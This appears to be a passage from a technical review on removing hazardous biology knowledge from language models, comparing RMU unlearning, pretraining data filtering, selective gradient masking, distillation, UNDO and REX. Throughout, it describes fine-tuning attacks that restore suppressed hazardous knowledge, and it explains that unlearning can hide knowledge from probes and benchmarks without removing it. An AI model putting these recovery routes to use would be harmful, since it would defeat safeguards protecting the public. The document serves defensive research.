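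To check for surviving knowledge, RMU's developers trained linear probes on the activity in every layer, and the probes' accuracy on the questions was only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would bring back the answers to two questions. The search succeeded on the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The developers took the probe results as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially, but they conceded that, because it changes only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

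The concession is more reliable than the probe results, because a probe can find only what is present in the model's internal activity, and RMU is designed to scramble that activity. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes fail on RMU models even though other researchers have extracted the hazardous answers with hand-written prompts.

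### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. For example, if a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that had learned the other year. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Rosati and colleagues' toy model would fail this standard because of the trace it retains, even though that trace is useless.

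Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and then fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them. If the model starts answering questions about the remaining fifth correctly, those answers must already have been in the weights, because fine-tuning on the other facts can't have taught them.

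The test doesn't need a control model that never saw the facts, provided the facts are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

They tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions grouped by subject, and a version of the WMDP questions without overlapping items. They compared RMU with two other methods. One raises the error on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The attack was small, at most six passes over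 628 questions.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. The rate slightly overstates how much came back, because correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 53%. That is 28 points above chance, compared with 35 for the original, or about four-fifths of the knowledge.

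Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, training on some of the removed years still brought back most of the others. The need to protect general knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the removed facts were so easy to recover.

The result was different for facts the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the random birthdays, then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would produce a rate of about 25%, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, tests that teach a model invented facts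 and then remove them make unlearning look more effective than it is. Zhou's savings also came from invented facts taught in fine-tuning, so they may understate how much remains of what a model learned in pretraining.

A high score after the attack is strong evidence that information survived, but a low score doesn't prove that it was removed. Deeb and Roger say that the test might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because repairing one part wouldn't restore the facts hidden in the others. They tried to create a difficult case by teaching a model birthdays in the first half of its layers, then training only the second half to hide some of them while still giving the others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly restored it to 83%. The test also works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming, where practice on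 one part helps with the rest.

The test dates from 2024. Later comparisons with filtered models support the same conclusion about RMU and measure how little work it adds for an attacker, though they don't use held-out facts in this way.

### RMU compared with filtering as models grow

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the error on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. They compared RMU, applied after unfiltered training, with document filtering and two kinds of token filtering. Neither kind of token filtering trains the model to predict medical tokens. Loss masking leaves those tokens in the model's input, while token removal replaces them with the blank marker described earlier. The table gives the results for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

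| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU after unfiltered training | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Before the attack, RMU looked by far the most thorough. Its error on medical papers was 10.73, about three times that of the model with token removal and close to the 11.5 expected from guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of this effect disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps. The filtered models started with much lower error, which fell more gradually.

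The small advantage of document filtering over RMU is doubtful evidence that filtering lasts longer. The fine-tuning steps were as large as those in Glarou and Jaggi's attack, which undid document filtering in about three steps. If Rathi and Radford's models recovered about as quickly, a ratio of 1.5 is a difference of only one step. As in Glarou and Jaggi's attack, a filtered model could also recover on this measure by learning the style of medical papers. A model treated with RMU still contains the medical knowledge, so it probably regains more of it by the time its error recovers. These problems matter less for the comparison with token removal, where the gap is much larger.

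Rathi and Radford repeated the comparison in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Whichever method had been used, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the medical knowledge, but this share fell most steeply for RMU. Filtering therefore becomes more resistant to fine-tuning relative to RMU as models grow. One plausible reason is that a larger model learns more medicine before RMU hides it, whereas a larger filtered model learns faster but still has to learn the medicine during fine-tuning. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

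### Learning in weights set aside for deletion

RMU and circuit breaking both act on knowledge that training has already spread through the model in ways nobody planned. Shilov and colleagues instead tried to control where the knowledge goes. In their method, selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject before training starts. The model trains on the hazardous text along with everything else, but that text can change only the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero.

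The rule depends on how the developer has labelled each piece of text:

| Label | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Reserved weights updated | Other weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Active | Yes | No |
| Safe | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Uncertain | Active | Yes | Yes |

For hazardous text, the training program calculates the gradient (the slope of the error) for every weight as usual. It then replaces the gradient for all the ordinary weights with zero. If θ_f stands for the reserved weights and θ_r for the others, the update is

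θ_f ← θ_f − η∇L, θ_r ← θ_r

Training on safe text with the reserved weights switched off prepares the model to work without them. Otherwise, it might rely on them for harmless subjects, and deleting them would do more damage.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model described earlier, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. They labelled the biology articles as hazardous, a random tenth of the rest as safe, and everything else as uncertain.

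Deleting the weights at the end is quick, but the developer has to prepare for it from the first step of pretraining by reserving those weights, labelling the text and applying the rule to every update. An ordinary base model has no reserved weights. Zeroing one attention head per layer would damage it without removing its knowledge of biology, because training on biology articles has changed all the other weights too. The work that selective gradient masking requires of a developer is therefore closer to filtering than to RMU, even though the model is trained on the hazardous data throughout.

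It also reduced performance on general subjects to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the reduction was equivalent to training with 38% less compute. The equivalent figure was 7% after removing only the biology articles, and 67% after the stricter filter, which removed those other subjects too.

To measure durability, the researchers gave the masked model and one treated with RMU the same fine-tuning as their filtered models.

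| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after unfiltered training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Stricter filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model needed about 85% less biology text than the model filtered for biology only. If we treat the filtered model as a rough control that never saw the material, 85% is the savings that remain after full exposure followed by RMU. This is far more than the 13% to 18% measured for a forgotten language and invented facts, which suggests that this kind of unlearning removes much less than ordinary forgetting does during long training on other material. The subjects, models and measures all differ, so we can't compare the sizes closely.

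Selective gradient masking did about as well as filtering. The 25-step difference from the weaker filter is too small to mean much.

A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models from earlier in training whose general performance was slightly worse than the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the model filtered for biology only. However, the masked model's biology error fell faster at first, and the researchers infer that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

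A more serious limitation is that, before deletion, the masked model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. One attention head and 64 hidden units per layer were apparently not enough to learn the subject properly. The recovery result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about removing knowledge that a model has learned well.

The researchers also trained a version that learned more biology. They reserved 256 hidden units per layer for the subject and let biology text update some shared weights. Before they deleted the reserved units, this version performed as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute. After deletion, the figure was 12%, compared with 5% for a model trained on data with biology filtered out. With a single training run, a developer could offer the full version to vetted biologists and the reduced one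 to everyone else. But the public version would keep the shared weights, and Shilov and colleagues do not report testing it with a fine-tuning attack. That test would show whether a model can learn a subject well and still lose it durably.

### When documents slip through

The main reason to use selective gradient masking despite its extra overhead is that labels are never perfect. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model trains on it. Selective gradient masking treats a missed document as uncertain, and the document could still update every weight, but in practice most of what the model learns from it seems to end up in the reserved part.

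Shilov and colleagues measured this with the English and Spanish stories mentioned earlier, for which they knew every correct label. They trained models with up to 64 million parameters on the stories and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. To express the results in tokens, they also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, then found the amount that gave the same error on Spanish as each masked model.

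With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the largest model read about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. The unlabelled text therefore had the lasting effect of less than 1% as much text in ordinary training. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was smaller in larger models. For a filter, the share is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. A filter would have had to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to match what masking achieved with labels that caught 80%.

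The researchers think the process reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish from labelled text, further Spanish text, labelled or not, mostly changes those weights. They checked this by measuring the size of the updates each kind of text would cause. Spanish did produce much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others. However, the ordinary weights would have received changes of similar size from both languages, so size alone doesn't explain why they learned so little Spanish. The model may also separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology less neatly than it separates Spanish from English, because the two kinds of biology share most of their vocabulary.

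The earlier results on Spanish suggest that, with ordinary filtering, the first few missed documents do the most harm. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels. The benefit of filtering, measured in the compute an unfiltered model would need to match it, fell roughly as a power of the error rate. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore reduces the benefit by the same proportion as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a few more errors can greatly reduce the benefit of an accurate filter. At high error rates the decline leveled off because little benefit was left. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

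A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by making it remove anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better in larger models, which could learn the harmless subjects well enough from the remaining text. They also found that very aggressive filtering still lowered general performance. O'Brien and colleagues did the same for hazardous biology by setting their classifier's threshold close to zero.

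These experiments measured only how much the models knew at the end of training. The speed of recovery could be more sensitive to missed text, since even a small leak made recovery much quicker in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments. Selective gradient masking might prevent much of this by storing what the model learns from missed examples in weights that the developer later deletes, but no one seems to have run the fine-tuning attack while varying how much text the labels miss.

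## Adding filtering to a base model that already exists

A developer can't filter text that a model has already been trained on. Unlearning takes little computation but is easy to undo, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage over it grows with model size. The other options take more computation. The developer can train the model further on filtered text, return to an earlier checkpoint and filter from there, use an unlearned version of the model to train new weights, or retrain from scratch.

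### The cost of filtering and the cost of a new run

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the computation for one of their training runs with the formula

C = 8.32 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this comes to 3.14 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Building and running their most expensive filter took 2.62 × 10^20, or 0.83% as many.

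About 70% of the computation used for filtering went to preparation, in which large language models labelled and rewrote example documents and the team trained the classifier. Running the finished classifier on the training data took about 0.25% of the computation of a training run. A developer who reused the classifier for a later model would need only that 0.25%.

These percentages are based on the number of operations, and filtering's share of processor time is much larger. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, or 2,880 hours of processor time, which is 18% of the 15,600 hours for a training run. The share of time is presumably larger because keyword searches and small classifiers leave much of each chip idle.

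By either measure, filtering adds fairly little to a training run the developer already plans. But a finished base model doesn't change unless someone retrains it on the filtered data. Filtering and retraining together take about 3.17 × 10^22 operations, 121 times as many as filtering alone.

### Training further or going back

Continued pretraining on filtered text is the simplest option. For a model like the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, another 50 billion tokens would take about 9% of the computation of a full training run. But this model has also read hazardous text during annealing, so it starts in a worse position than a model filtered only during annealing. By the earlier estimate, even filtering only during annealing would achieve little.

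Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide limited direct evidence in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They fine-tuned three existing models on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science parts removed. The models' WMDP-Bio scores went from 83.2% to 84.0%, from 83.4% to 84.5% and from 78.9% to 78.8%, so the test showed no detectable loss of knowledge. The learning rate was very low and the training was short, so this rules out only a quick loss.

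Restarting from an earlier checkpoint removes all the later exposure. Restarting a Deep Ignorance run at 400 billion tokens would take 27% of the computation of a full run, and restarting at 250 billion would take 55%. By 250 billion tokens, the model has already trained on roughly 21 billion flagged tokens, about 70 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning attack used. It would then train on 300 billion filtered tokens. In the *Hubble* experiments, 75 billion tokens were enough for a small model to stop reproducing inserted texts, so restarting at 250 billion might cause real forgetting. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly such a model would relearn hazardous biology.

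This option also requires the checkpoint, and preferably the saved optimiser state. Many open-weight releases include only the finished weights, so other people can't restart the run.

### Distillation into new weights

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its weights to match. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

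D = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. The error is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, not from the token that actually came next.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model loses knowledge when it is trained to imitate a model that was never trained on the data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the hazardous subject, and trained a control model on only the English. They then trained the first model and a randomly initialized model to match the control's predictions on both languages. Both learned to match the control almost perfectly.

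The team next fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and recording the fastest recovery. The exposed model relearned Korean much faster than the control, while the model that had started from random weights took about as long as the control. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction were the ones to keep.

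This is discouraging for continued pretraining. The exposed model had trained to behave like a model that had never learned Korean, on about as much text as its original pretraining used, yet the old training still helped it relearn Korean. Training on ordinary filtered text would target the old knowledge less directly. However, the matching text included Korean, which may have kept the model's internal features for that language in use, so training on English alone might have caused more forgetting.

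A developer who had a never-exposed model could release it, so Lee and colleagues tested a more practical version. They applied unlearning to the exposed model, then used it as the teacher for a new model with the same design but random starting weights. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every token an equal probability on unwanted text. On the arithmetic task, MaxEnt reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

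The students relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the control model, which had never been exposed to those skills. RMU gave weaker results on arithmetic, where the teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 7% of the unwanted problems right. How well a student resists relearning therefore seems to depend on how well the unlearning worked in its teacher.

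The distillation text still contained Korean, but the teacher's predictions for it were nearly useless, so the student could learn little of the language from them. The developer needs labelled examples only for the unlearning step, and in these experiments those examples amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The unlearned teacher works as a kind of filter. If it still predicts some hazardous passages well, the student can learn from those predictions, much as an ordinary model learns from documents that a filter misses. For both this method and selective gradient masking, hazardous biology would be a harder test than a separate language.

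### Partly randomising the old weights

Distilling into random weights means repeating a whole pretraining run. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer unlearns the unwanted subject, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and repairs the copy by distillation from the undamaged version. The damage follows the formula

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

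where θ_suppressed stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, α sets the amount of damage between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.5, its random draw is −0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old weight remains.

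The researchers continued distillation until the copy regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted subjects or completed one pass through the pretraining data. They measured robustness as

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is a model's performance on the unwanted subject after a relearning attack. R is 0 if the new model is no more durable than the unlearned one, and 1 if it is as durable as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

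More damage gave more durability but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, the relationship was roughly proportional, and even an α of 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower. In the arithmetic experiment, durability improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of filtering with 60% to 80% as many training steps.

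The highest α tested was 0.8, which shrinks each old weight to a fifth of its size before noise is added. Light damage did not completely remove the unwanted skill, which suggests that the skill depended on weights throughout the model rather than on small changes made late in training. What remained of the old weights probably still helped, since UNDO needed fewer steps than training from scratch.

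But α doesn't show how far back in pretraining a developer has to go. Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes only what the model learned after it, whereas UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, regardless of when the learning happened. Korean also made up half of the exposed model's training text. Hazardous biology makes up far less of ordinary training data, so removing it might take more or less damage.

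The team also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model trained on 2 trillion tokens. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of that number. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At an α of 0.6, Gemma did no better than guessing. The small language and arithmetic models had recovered from the same amount of damage, but doing so took about 35% and 20% of their pretraining text, respectively. For Gemma, those shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as the team used.

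The researchers therefore used an α of 0.25 for the main test on WMDP. UNDO slowed the return of the hazardous knowledge after unlearning with either MaxEnt or RMU, even under the most effective of several fine-tuning attacks. But it lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points, and other methods balanced durability and general knowledge similarly well. UNDO had a clear advantage over other unlearning methods only in the small models.

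### Comparing the costs

We can use the Deep Ignorance formula to estimate how much computation each option would take for a model of that size. The table leaves out filtering, which would add less than 1% of the computation of a full run. For distillation, it includes running the teacher on the text, at two operations per parameter per token.

| Option | Further tokens | Operations | Share of a full run | Hazardous knowledge that could remain |
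|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on filtered text | 50 billion | 2.9 × 10^21 | 9% | Whatever the model doesn't forget |
| Restart just before annealing | 50 billion | 2.9 × 10^21 | 9% | Knowledge from 500 billion tokens |
| Restart at 250 billion tokens | 300 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 | 55% | Knowledge from 250 billion tokens |
| UNDO at its strongest setting | 330–440 billion | 2.3–3.1 × 10^22 | 74–99% | Traces in the old weights and what the teacher still reveals |
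| Distillation into random weights | 550 billion | 3.9 × 10^22 | 124% | What the teacher still reveals |
| Retraining on filtered text | 550 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 100% | What the filter misses |

The reported saving of 20% to 40% from UNDO counts only the student's training steps. Including the teacher reduces the saving to between 1% and 26%. Both ranges hold for a 7-billion-parameter model only if it needs the same share of its original training as models with 100 to 300 million parameters, which no one has tested.

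Distillation into random weights would take more computation than retraining on filtered text. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to label the whole corpus, which Lee and colleagues argue is often infeasible at scale. But O'Brien and colleagues screened hundreds of millions of documents with a keyword blocklist, ran a classifier only on the flagged ones, and used less than 1% of the computation of a training run. A developer who has the original text and the resources for a new run should therefore probably filter and retrain.

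Many developers already plan to distil their models into smaller versions that cost less to run. For them, unlearning the teacher first adds very little cost. This may be the best use of the method, although these experiments tested only students the same size as their teachers.

### Attempts with larger models

Two studies from October 2026 tried to give larger existing models some of the durability of filtered ones without retraining them from scratch. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a filtered Deep Ignorance model as the teacher for Zephyr-7B-beta, which had learned some of the excluded biology. They had Zephyr generate text and trained it to bring its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. They also trained it on ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities.

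The researchers compared this with RMU by fine-tuning both versions on school mathematics. The WMDP-Bio scores below are for the version of the test that doesn't show the answer options.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, before → after fine-tuning | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% → 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.1% → 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr after distillation | 31.3% → 32.0% | 51.4% |

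The distilled model kept its low score much better than the RMU model, but it started with more biology knowledge and lost more general ability. Since mathematics can't have taught the RMU model any biology, the original Zephyr probably scored at least 36%. If Zephyr scored exactly 36%, the distilled model still had more than half of Zephyr's advantage over guessing.

This test shows that harmless fine-tuning doesn't easily bring the knowledge back, but not how the model would respond to training on biology papers. The student kept its old weights, with no randomisation, and the experiment with Korean suggests that imitation alone leaves much of the old knowledge available for relearning.

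Shang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate experiment on refusals. They distilled the safety-pretrained model by Maini and colleagues into an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the student on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. After fine-tuning on mathematics alone, the student complied with 21% of harmful requests, compared with 38% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful examples, the rates were 51% and 57%. The student's advantage disappeared from 20% upwards, although the teacher still complied with only 23% of requests after the same fine-tuning at 20%.

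Jin and colleagues instead tried to move the hazardous knowledge into weights that a developer can delete. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. The developer adds eight experts to each layer, each starting as a copy of an existing expert that is used more for hazardous text than for general text. The developer then trains the model further under much the same rule as selective gradient masking, with the added experts as the reserved weights.

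Unlike selective gradient masking, REX can start from a finished model. At the end, the developer deletes the added experts and applies a light version of RMU to the rest of the model. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after the 250 million tokens of instruction training without life-science material.

| Model | Original | REX, before → after training | RMU alone, before → after training |
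|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

REX did much better than RMU, but the researchers put the added experts back before the instruction training and deleted them again afterwards. Much of what the model learned or recovered about biology could therefore have gone into the deleted weights. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so fine-tuning would change the remaining weights directly. The result shows that a developer can continue its own post-training without bringing back most of the hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't measure how well the released model would resist an attack.

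The remaining weights also seem to hold much of the knowledge. The REX models gained 8 to 25 points from training data that contained no life science. In Intern-S2, deleting the added experts lowered the score from 79.4% to only 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. More than two-thirds of the total drop came from a method that fine-tuning easily undoes. Still, REX lets a developer keep a complete version for authorised researchers and release a restricted one to the public. The public version of Qwen3.5 scored 78.7% on MMLU, compared with 82.4% for the original.

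### What developers disclose

Anyone deciding whether an existing model needs this treatment must first know what it was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues cite public documents from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data. These include Google's Gemma 3 technical report and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. According to the team, none gives precise details of what the developer filtered and how, how much it removed, or how it checked the results.

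These details determine how much protection to expect. "Harmful content" can mean toxic language, for which filtering seems to give little lasting protection, or specific scientific knowledge, for which it gives much more. A developer may also describe its pretraining data without saying whether the filter covered annealing, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the four schedules it used.

Unlearning can lower a model's WMDP-Bio score by hiding hazardous knowledge, so a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. A company that wants to build on someone else's open weights could fine-tune a copy on harmless text and test it again. If the score rises sharply on the version of the test that doesn't show answer options, the model probably had hidden knowledge. If the score stays low, the knowledge may be absent or only better hidden.

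### Models built on older open weights

An older open-weight model may already have been trained on hazardous text, and a developer who builds on it can filter only the data they add. The developer also can't withdraw copies of the original model that people have already downloaded, so an attacker who needs only the hazardous facts can get them from those copies.

Retrofitting could still help if the new version is much more capable than the old one, because an attacker would find it harder to combine the new abilities with the old knowledge in a single model. But the attacker could ask the older model for the facts and put its answers into the newer model's prompt, where even a filtered model could use them. Retrofitting is therefore most useful for base models whose weights are not yet public.

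Older models can also pass on their knowledge through training data. Developers often train new models on text or predictions from existing ones, and this distillation transfers whatever knowledge their outputs contain. A developer who filters web pages for a new model but also trains it on an older model's answers about biology could reintroduce the excluded subject. To prevent this, the developer would have to filter those answers too, or use unlearning to remove the subject from the older model before generating them.
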